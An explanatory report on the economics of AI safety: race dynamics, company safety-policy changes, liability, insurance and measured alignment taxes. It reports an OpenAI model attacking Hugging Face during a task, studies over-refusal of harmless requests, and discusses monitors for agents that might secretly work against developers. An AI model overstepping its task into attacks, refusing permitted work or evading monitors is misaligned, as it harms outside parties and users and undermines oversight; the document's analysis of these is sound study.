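Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

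s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.

With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Each of the two teams would double its expected payoff if both took full precautions, but neither would gain by doing so alone. The risk is this high even though the teams take the danger into account and disaster is the worst outcome for them too.

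The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If e falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. Doubling µ has the same effect, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More information makes the race more dangerous. When µ and e are 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know their own capabilities, or if both know each other's. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak and has to catch up, or if it leads and knows its rival is close. AI companies publish their test scores, so they know a good deal about one another.

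The race model leaves out customers and assumes the race happens only once. A company that releases an AI system three months late usually still has customers and another system to sell. Askell and colleagues note that companies can benefit from entering a market late by learning from the leader's research and from how buyers respond. The race model fits best if the first company to build a very powerful system gains a lasting advantage. It also covers only precautions that slow a company down, so it doesn't imply that companies will stop offering logs or spending caps that customers want.

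### What companies have written into policy

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety policies to account for less careful competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its policy for handling AI capable of severe harm. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement.

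Under the full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has taken this step. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. It must also share information to support the claim that it is more protective.

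These conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose its filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stops 60 percent. OpenAI could let its filter drop to 65 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to judge that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, but this is easier to argue once criminals can get similar help from the rival. If every company adopted the same clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own.

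Anthropic's change was larger. Its original policy set levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped this commitment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", because the old wording had bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

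Anthropic explained the change in terms close to the race argument. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

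These policies are good evidence that two leading AI companies take the race seriously enough to plan for it. They are weaker evidence that competition leaves the companies no choice, since blaming rivals is a convenient way to justify relaxing a burdensome promise. They are also little evidence about customers, because the companies' stated reasons concern rival developers and regulation. A month before the change, Daniela Amodei had said that Anthropic's guardrails drove demand. Her claim and the companies' reasons can both be true, since a bank may pay for a model that resists hidden commands, but it gains nothing if the supplier stops training its next model for six months.

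A company that is allowed to relax a safeguard may still keep it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels, and therefore required stronger safeguards. By June, Anthropic had also held back a model over fears of cyberattacks, although it no longer had a pledge to pause.

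### Concentrating safeguards on dangerous tasks

The race argument is weaker if safeguards add little to a company's total costs, and even an expensive safeguard adds little if it applies to few tasks. If a safeguard makes a task cost m times as much and a company applies it to a fraction f of its tasks, the total cost rises by f(m − 1) times its original level. For example, if 1 percent of tasks cost ten times as much, the total rises by 0.01 × 9, or 9 percent. Applying the same safeguard to every task would multiply the total by ten.

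Applying the safeguard only to risky tasks could change the outcome for companies A and B. Suppose all the accidents come from a tenth of the tasks. If a company applied the safeguard only to these, it might cut the safeguard's cost from $20 million to $2 million and the profit it risks losing to a rival from $30 million to $3 million. Dropping the safeguard would then gain the company $5 million but still cost it $25 million in reputational damage, so it would keep the safeguard even if its rival didn't.

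Buyers can concentrate their controls too. The retailer might let only one of its agents send payments and have the others submit requests to it, so only that agent needs the strictest checks. This also reduces the delay Gwern describes. If an AI takes one minute per decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, checking every decision doubles the time, but checking one in a hundred adds only 1 percent.

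OpenAI already monitors its own models with a version of this approach. It strengthened the monitoring after one of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes classifiers that pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the added computing cost at about 20 percent. The effect on OpenAI's total costs depends on how much work it monitors, so if the 20 percent applies to a quarter of its computing, for example, the total rises by 5 percent.

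Concentrating safeguards on dangerous tasks works less well when those tasks are hard to recognise. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguard makes a task cost ten times as much. With perfect screening, costs rise by only 0.9 percent. But if the screen catches 95 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, it flags about 5.1 percent of all tasks. Costs then rise by about 46 percent, almost entirely because of false alarms, and one dangerous task in 20 still gets through. Running the screen also adds a cost to every task.

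Some dangerous tasks look exactly like legitimate ones. A security firm and a criminal may both ask an AI to find flaws in the same software. An attacker can also split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, so the AI company has to examine patterns across requests or even accounts. When the danger comes from the agent's own behaviour, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, it can arise during a task that nobody marked as risky.

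A safeguard's cost can be small on average but large for particular customers. Suppose the safeguard makes 1 percent of all tasks ten times as expensive, and all of those tasks come from security firms. A less restricted rival could win those firms by undercutting only the price they pay, while everyone else stayed with the safer supplier.

Some safety measures affect every use of a model. If a company delays a model by six months because 1 percent of its uses are dangerous, customers with harmless uses wait six months too. Anthropic's old pledge to pause would also have delayed the next model for every customer, including those who only wanted to process invoices.

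## The case that buyers pay only for limits that protect them

People who take a third position agree that buyers pay for reliability and for controls they operate themselves, because these prevent losses the buyers would otherwise bear. But they don't expect buyers to pay for limits that protect only outsiders, unless law or insurance makes the buyer or the AI company pay for the harm.

### When most of the loss falls on others

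In the invoice example, an agent's value to the retailer was its benefit minus the cost of checking and the expected loss from mistakes, and the retailer bore all of that loss. Now suppose both agents behave as before, but the retailer's contracts make its suppliers bear 90 percent of the loss from each bad payment.

| Per invoice | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus checking | $9.00 | $7.00 |
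| Expected loss to the retailer | $1.50 | $0.05 |
| **Value to the retailer** | **$7.50** | **$6.95** |
| Expected loss to others | $13.50 | $0.45 |
| **Value to everyone** | **−$6.00** | **$6.50** |

The retailer now gains 55 cents per invoice by choosing the unrestricted agent, which costs other firms an extra $13.05. The retailer can know all of these figures and still choose that agent.

A fairly small change in the retailer's share of losses would reverse its decision. If the retailer bears a share k of each loss, the unrestricted agent is worth 9 − 15k to it and the restricted one 7 − 0.5k. The two are equal when k is just under 14 percent, so raising the retailer's share from 10 to 14 percent would make it buy the restricted agent. If no restricted agent were on sale, the retailer would keep using the unrestricted one until its share reached 60 percent.

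Making the AI company pay instead of the retailer has much the same effect. If the unrestricted agent's supplier had to compensate the other firms, it would need to charge at least $13.50 per invoice for an agent worth $7.50 to the retailer. The restricted agent's supplier would need to charge only 45 cents. Whether the retailer or the AI company is responsible, someone has to trace the loss to the agent, and the responsible company has to be able to pay.

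A misuse classifier that blocks help with biological weapons is harder to justify commercially than the payment limit, because it prevents no losses for the retailer. Any commercial reason to run it must come from elsewhere.

### Safety work that pays for itself

James Brady of Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, looks for safety measures that companies would adopt for profit. He calls these "alignment windfalls", meaning investments that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. He defines an "alignment tax" as an investment that the company expects to help with alignment but to hurt its bottom line over the same period.

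Brady's main example is the product his company, Elicit, sells. It breaks a research task into small steps modelled on how researchers conduct systematic reviews. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the results, so they want to see how the system reached them. Brady has an interest in presenting the product this way, but the example fits the third position well because the users paying for transparency are the people a mistake would harm.

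A measure can be a windfall in one case and a tax in another, even if it benefits the public equally in both. A payment limit, for example, may be a windfall for an AI company whose customers bear their own losses and a tax for one whose customers pass them on. The short period matters too, since a safeguard that costs money for two years before winning over a large bank would count as a tax. Start-ups may look even less far ahead. Brady says they tend to pursue whatever seems most promising for the next month or two. He thinks regulation could change what companies build by making unsafe methods more expensive.

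In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that companies could build profitable businesses on this overlap by selling tools that customers want today and that will also make AGI safer, such as software that monitors agents or attacks them to find their weaknesses. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that could do AI safety research itself. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

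Hobbhahn's argument depends on the same methods working for two problems. Many companies want to stop agents from leaking private data, and a few AI companies will also need to stop a much more capable system from secretly working against them. If the same kind of monitor can catch both, sales to customers with the first problem pay for progress on the second, and their feedback improves the product faster than research alone would. Hobbhahn suggests that AI safety could grow into a market comparable to IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10 percent of the IT market. He accepts that the argument fails for anyone who expects AGI to work very differently from current systems.

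Apollo now sells monitoring tools for coding agents, so Hobbhahn is an interested party. But in a longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, he acknowledges that broad demand for monitoring has "not yet been verified in practice". He also warns that the need to make money can pull a company away from the most important safety problems.

In the LessWrong discussion of the longer version, a commenter who was considering building "safety monitors" worried that these might really be products that make AI more reliable for business. The commenter suggested asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same thing. If it would, the product may mainly help companies deploy AI sooner. Apollo's side conceded in reply that good monitors would make commercial AI more useful, but considered them very unlikely to advance the most capable models,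 which hundreds of people already work on full-time. The commenter answered that more useful AI also makes it more profitable to develop the next model.

A similar suspicion applies to safety benchmarks, whose scores can rise simply because models become more capable. Monitors have a further problem, which is that a customer can buy one that could protect outsiders and not use it to protect them. The retailer might set its monitor to flag bad payments but not cases where shoppers are talked out of refunds they are owed. The AI company could still learn something useful from the sale, but the shoppers would be no safer.

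### Making companies pay for their AI's mistakes

A court or tribunal can give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others by making it pay for that harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in the Canadian province of British Columbia made the airline honour a discount that didn't exist but that its chatbot had promised a customer. The customer would otherwise have paid for the chatbot's mistake. The ruling gives airlines a financial reason to want chatbots that quote only their published fare rules. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites the case as a sign of larger claims to come.

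The company that used the chatbot had to pay, not the one that built the underlying technology. This gives buyers a reason to pay for reliability and limits, but the case concerned one customer's discount and provides little evidence about harm that is harder to trace. Its effect on purchases is also unclear. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI liability, told the Financial Times that legal liability had held back wider use of AI at larger companies.

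AI companies can face claims directly too. According to PYMNTS, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI-generated search summaries defamed it. If Wolf River wins, Google will have to pay for a harm that readers of the summaries may never have noticed.

Contracts between AI companies and their customers also affect who pays for an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's contracts limit its liability, but Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company warns investors in its stock market listing prospectus that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do. Customers bear more of the loss if the limits hold, which gives them more reason to restrict their agents, while Anthropic has more reason to do so if the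 limits fail. Anthropic also describes the law as unsettled on basic questions, such as whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service. Until courts answer these questions, neither side can reliably estimate the cost of a mistake.

Some of this uncertainty should soon shrink in the European Union. A revised Product Liability Directive applies from December 9, 2026, according to Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors* and its companion guide for customers. The directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It doesn't compensate companies, so it wouldn't help the firms that lose money to the retailer's bad payments.

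### What insurance does to the incentive

Liability gives a company less reason to be careful if someone else pays. Most losses from AI agents currently fall under "silent" cover, older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk as largely unpriced. Trout works for AIUC, and PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance.

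Suppose the law now makes the retailer pay for all the damage its agent does, and the retailer has insurance. Its choice of agent then depends on how the insurer treats AI. The figures below ignore the insurer's own costs and any part of a claim that the retailer pays itself.

| How the policy treats AI losses | Value of the unrestricted agent | Value of the restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Covers them at no extra charge | $9.00 | $7.00 |
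| Charges all users the average loss, $7.75 | $1.25 | −$0.75 |
| Charges each user its agent's expected loss | −$6.00 | $6.50 |
| Excludes them | −$6.00 | $6.50 |

With silent cover, the retailer prefers the unrestricted agent by $2 per invoice, even though the retailer is legally responsible for the whole loss. That margin is larger than when 90 percent of the loss fell on others. Charging every customer an average premium, which assumes equal numbers of each agent, drives away customers with the safer agent. Insurance encourages restraint only if the premium reflects how the customer's agent behaves, or if the customer has no cover for AI.

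American insurers have started to exclude AI. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, published forms that remove cover for claims arising from generative AI. By July 31, 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of AI exclusions, and 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal (2026) expected insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, but said aggressive ones could make their policies less attractive. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

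Cyber insurers, by contrast, are generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). A cyber policy usually pays after a specific security event, such as a break-in. But an agent can cause a loss while using access that the company deliberately gave it, and insurers have few past claims to help them estimate how often this will happen.

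An exclusion can change a purchase only if the customer knows about it. Under ISO's broadest form, a contractor that used AI for a single cost estimate could have a later claim excluded. Rosanes notes that large construction companies employ people who watch for such clauses, but small ones depend on their brokers. Insure Your Agent tells small businesses whose policies exclude AI that they can negotiate an amendment, find a specialist insurer or restrict the agent to tasks their existing policy covers. The last option matches the demand for restraint that the third position predicts, but the advice doesn't show how many businesses follow it.

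Some specialist AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law. Policies on sale cover between $2 million and $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found insurers specialising in particular failures, such as invented answers or models that become less accurate over time. They relied on public claims rather than signed contracts, and advertised cover can differ from what an insurer will pay, so buyers need to read the contract closely.

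Certification could help insurers price each agent separately. In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents after they passed AIUC's certification, AIUC-1. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the process involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The deal is reasonable evidence that one supplier thinks business customers want certified and insured agents, but both companies profit if customers do, and the announcement describes sales that were already accelerating.

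### Disasters too large to insure

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but the shortage of cover is real. A year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers wouldn't fully cover them, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that figure was disputed.

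An AI company without insurance has to pay claims itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. This reason weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay, and insurance with a low coverage limit adds little. Suppose a misuse classifier reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 million a year to the public. An insurer that would owe at most $50 million would save an average of only $50,000 a year, so it has no reason to reduce the premium by more than that.

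Insurers also have reason to avoid the losses that an AI company's own safeguards could best prevent. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. For the largest disasters, they suggest that AI companies insure one another through a shared fund, with governments covering part of the loss. Without such an arrangement, insurance mainly rewards customers for their own controls.

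Anthropic does have one private reason to care about disasters it wouldn't have to pay for, because it could lose business after a rival's mistake. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. But shared damage of this kind didn't stop companies A and B from dropping their safeguards in the earlier example.

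### Duties that apply before anything goes wrong

Regulators can require a restriction before a court has put a dollar value on the harm. In the reworked example, the unrestricted agent is worth only 55 cents more per invoice to the retailer. If the retailer processes 100,000 invoices a year, an expected fine of just over $55,000 would make the restricted agent the better choice for it and spare other firms about $1.3 million in losses.

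The EU's AI Act takes this approach with systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The supplier has to pay for features such as automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system, and the company using the system has to pay staff to oversee it. A bank might have wanted the logs anyway, but the Act also requires protections that mainly benefit applicants.

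Insure Your Agent gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Act becomes fully enforceable, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Any company that has already bought a more restricted system because of these duties did so before they applied, and the delay gives others a reason to wait.

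### Paperwork and escape routes

If a company can satisfy a rule with paperwork, it may buy the paperwork instead of the restriction. Suppose the retailer can pass an audit of its unrestricted agent by spending 20 cents per invoice on paperwork. The unrestricted agent is then worth $7.30 to the retailer, still more than the restricted agent's $6.95, and other firms lose as much as before.

AIUC-1 shows how this could happen. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that suppliers choose both the auditor and the agent it examines. Documents alone can satisfy some of the "Safety" and "Society" controls. AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply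 that they would lose money if certified agents failed. Their argument is stronger the more of each claim AIUC has to pay, and it doesn't apply to harm the policies exclude.

Small suppliers can escape most liability because a company can't pay out more than it has. A larger company could exploit this by hiring a small contractor to run its riskiest agents. Requiring suppliers to carry insurance would solve much of this problem if insurers offered enough cover and charged more for dangerous systems.

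Foreign open-weight models are harder to control through developer liability, because the developer may be outside the court's jurisdiction and users can remove its safeguards. Buyer liability still works in many of these cases. An airline that is liable for its chatbot has the same reason to limit it whether the model comes from California or China. Buyer liability doesn't help when a criminal downloads a model to attack a hospital, because no legitimate buyer is involved and the criminal won't buy insurance.

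The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raises a related doubt about restricting access to dangerous models in a report described in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. It notes that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on tests of cyberattack skills as Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to limited users. It also put Chinese developers roughly six months behind American ones. Fining an American company for weak safeguards might then delay an attack by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if hospitals and software companies used it to repair their systems, but those organizations would receive most of the benefit while the AI company bore the cost of the restriction.

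## Whether safety training makes models more or less useful

The invoice example used invented figures, in which the restricted agent saved the retailer $8 per invoice and the unrestricted one saved $10. A safer model doesn't have to be less useful. Researchers have mostly measured the difference in usefulness for safety training, which changes the model itself rather than adding a cap or a log around it.

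### Training on human preferences

A newly built language model only predicts how a text will continue. Given a question, it may write more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Developers make it useful with further training, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT.

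OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further to give answers that the second model predicted would rank highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. These results mattered commercially because the test requests came mostly from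 OpenAI's customers, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The training also made InstructGPT score lower than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing how a passage continues, and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing more of the text GPT-3 had learned from into the training, and the contractors liked the resulting model just as much.

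The tests on which scores fell were a poor guide to what customers wanted. About 46 percent of customers' requests asked the model to generate text, and under 3 percent asked it to answer questions about a given passage. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on large collections of standard language tasks. The contractors preferred these versions to a simpler version of InstructGPT less than 30 percent of the time, but preferred the full InstructGPT to that same simpler version 73 percent of the time.

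But InstructGPT is weaker evidence about restrictions than about usefulness, because the contractors mostly rewarded the model for doing what the customer asked. It wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and it didn't improve significantly on tests of social bias.

The training's effect also seems to depend on the size of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar training to models of many sizes. The small models did worse on language tests afterwards. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it contained a few. Bai and colleagues also collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two goals partly conflicted.

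### Whether the tax can be negative

Some AI safety researchers treat RLHF as an early case of a negative alignment tax because it made models both less toxic and more useful. Every leading AI company adopted it, probably because a company without it couldn't compete. These researchers hope to find more such methods. A safety method that also makes models much more capable would spread without any law or agreement, because even a company that cared only about profit would use it.

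Critics reply that a method can make a model both safer and more useful even if the safety part makes it less useful than it could be. RLHF teaches a model to do whatever the raters reward. If a company told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, the model might be even more useful. Suppose a company trains three versions of a model and counts how many of its customers' tasks each one does well.

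| Version | Tasks done well |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40% |
| Trained only to be helpful | 75% |
| Trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests | 72% |

The last version scores 32 points higher than the original but 3 points lower than the version trained only to be helpful. The 3-point gap is the one that matters for competition, because a rival can sell the helpful-only version.

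The optimists have a reasonable answer for methods whose safety part can't be removed. For example, a developer can reward a model for each correct step of its reasoning rather than only for the final answer. This may make the model better at hard problems and its reasoning easier to check, and a rival can't leave out the safety part and keep the rest. However, critics add that safety research should be compared with the best other use of the same money. If $1 million of safety research raises a model's score by 2 points and $1 million of ordinary research raises it by 5, a company that chooses the safety research gives up 3 points.

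### How researchers calculate it

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. If the score falls from 60 to 55, the tax is 5 points. If it rises to 62, the tax is −2.

Other definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train safer reasoning models without reducing their general ability, sets the tax at zero unless the score falls. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Researchers using either definition could find that safety training improved a model, but they wouldn't report the improvement as a negative tax.

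### Large losses in reasoning models

Some of the largest measured taxes come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They compared examples in which the refusal followed a long chain of thought with examples in which it followed a short, fixed thought. They averaged the model's scores on two mathematics tests and a test of PhD-level science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

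| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After training to reason | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points when it used long refusals and by 31 points when it used short ones. The short refusals made the model much safer but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training.

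Huang and colleagues tested two other reasoning models, but only on the science questions. With short refusals, each lost about 15 points. With long refusals, one lost only 1 point, while the other lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

These losses are probably larger than a commercial developer would accept. The experiment used only refusals as training data, without the general material that had protected InstructGPT's performance. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how companies build such models, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek works on safety and reasoning together in its final stage of training. Some of the scores are also imprecise. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 30 percent after training on long refusals amounts to three problems.

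Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models don't lose performance from safety training, because this model was more than twice the size of the smaller one that improved in Bai and colleagues' tests. The training method seems to matter at least as much as size.

### Reducing the tax

Sun and colleagues think part of the tax is a kind of forgetting. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step has a direction. A step that improves refusals may also undo changes that had taught the model to write code. Their method estimates which directions matter for general abilities and removes them from each safety step:

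new step = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩uⱼ

Here g is the original safety step, each uⱼ is a direction that matters for some general ability, and ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ is how far the safety step moves in that direction. In two dimensions, suppose the safety step is (3, 4) and general ability depends on the first dimension, so u is (1, 0). The new step is (0, 4), which keeps the movement that affects only safety and removes the movement that would harm the model's other abilities.

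The experiments used two small open-weight models and 10,000 safety examples. The tax below is averaged over six general tests, including tests of factual knowledge and instruction following. The safety score comes from a test of how well the models resist dangerous requests.

| | Tax | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, ordinary safety training** | 5.1 | 44.8 | 95.5 |
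| **Qwen, new method** | 1.9 | 44.8 | 97.1 |
| **Llama, ordinary safety training** | 6.3 | 56.6 | 99.9 |
| **Llama, new method** | 1.4 | 56.6 | 94.5 |

The method removed more than half of the tax in both models, though it made Llama somewhat less safe. It also lengthened one stage of training by about 60 percent, which is another drawback of safety training. Both models already had some safety training from their developers, so the figures measure the tax from adding more.

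Some losses that a business would notice don't show up in the average. After ordinary safety training, Llama's score for general knowledge fell by only 2 points, but its score for following instructions fell from 67 to 43. The new method brought this back up to 58. A retailer whose agent has to fill in forms exactly as told would care much more about the instruction-following score than about the average.

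When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to one kind of safety training, Llama's average on the general tests rose by 0.7 points, and its safety score rose by the same amount, from 56.6 to 57.3. The gain on the general tests looks like a negative tax, but the added examples had mostly diluted the safety training, so the model didn't become much safer.

Researchers have tried several other ways to reduce the safety tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and another study got a better balance between safety and reasoning by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that an earlier study got good results by blending the parameters of the models before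 and after training, though a small loss remained. This work is encouraging for companies that want to sell safe models, since much of the tax seems to come from crude training methods.

### Comparing a model with its unrestricted twin

General tests rarely include requests that sound dangerous, so they can miss cases where safety training worsens answers to harmless requests. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). They gave these to four open-weight models and to copies with the refusal mechanism removed, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. They define the cost of safety as the share of comparisons that the altered copy won.

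In English, the copy with its refusals removed won about 50 percent of comparisons for Llama, 28 percent for Qwen2.5 and 18 percent for Gemma. Two identical models would each win about half, so the judge usually preferred the safer versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma. This isn't good evidence that safety training makes models more useful, however, because removing the refusals damaged the models in other ways. Gemma's average score on ordinary tests in several languages fell from 66 to 62.

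The differences between languages are more informative. The altered copy's share of wins was higher in five other languages than in English, by 19 points for Gemma and 11 points for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests, the gap shrank to 6 points for Gemma and zero for Qwen2.5. Gemma refused 22 percent of the hardest innocent requests in English and 53 percent in Vietnamese, so a retailer in Hanoi could find it much more annoying than a retailer in Chicago does. However, Llama showed almost no gap between languages, and Qwen3 showed the reverse.

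Yoon and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes close to the comparison the critics of the negative tax ask for. They trained two copies of one model, each on a single mixture of 80,000 examples. Both copies got the same 60,000 general examples. The other 20,000 were safety examples for one copy and more general examples for the other. In English, the copy without safety training won 58 percent of comparisons, so safety training made the model somewhat less helpful. In four other languages, the same copy won 42 percent on average. They attribute the difference in this family of models to safety training that failed to take effect outside English, which means that users in those languages were also less protected. The experiment used one small model and only requests that sound dangerous, so it doesn't measure the tax on ordinary work.

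### What refusals cost

A refusal can make a model useless for a request without making it less capable. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Fully trained models refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions, such as those on religious tolerance or domestic violence, and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. The paper calls this 11.5-point gap a safety tax, although it measures refusals, not changes in test scores.

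The models often seemed able to answer questions they refused. When a model refused a sensitive question, its internal probabilities for the possible answers matched the real survey results slightly better than its answers to other sensitive questions did. Over three stages of training, one model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 percent, but its answers didn't become less accurate. Such a model would be much less useful to a market research firm, even if its test scores were excellent.

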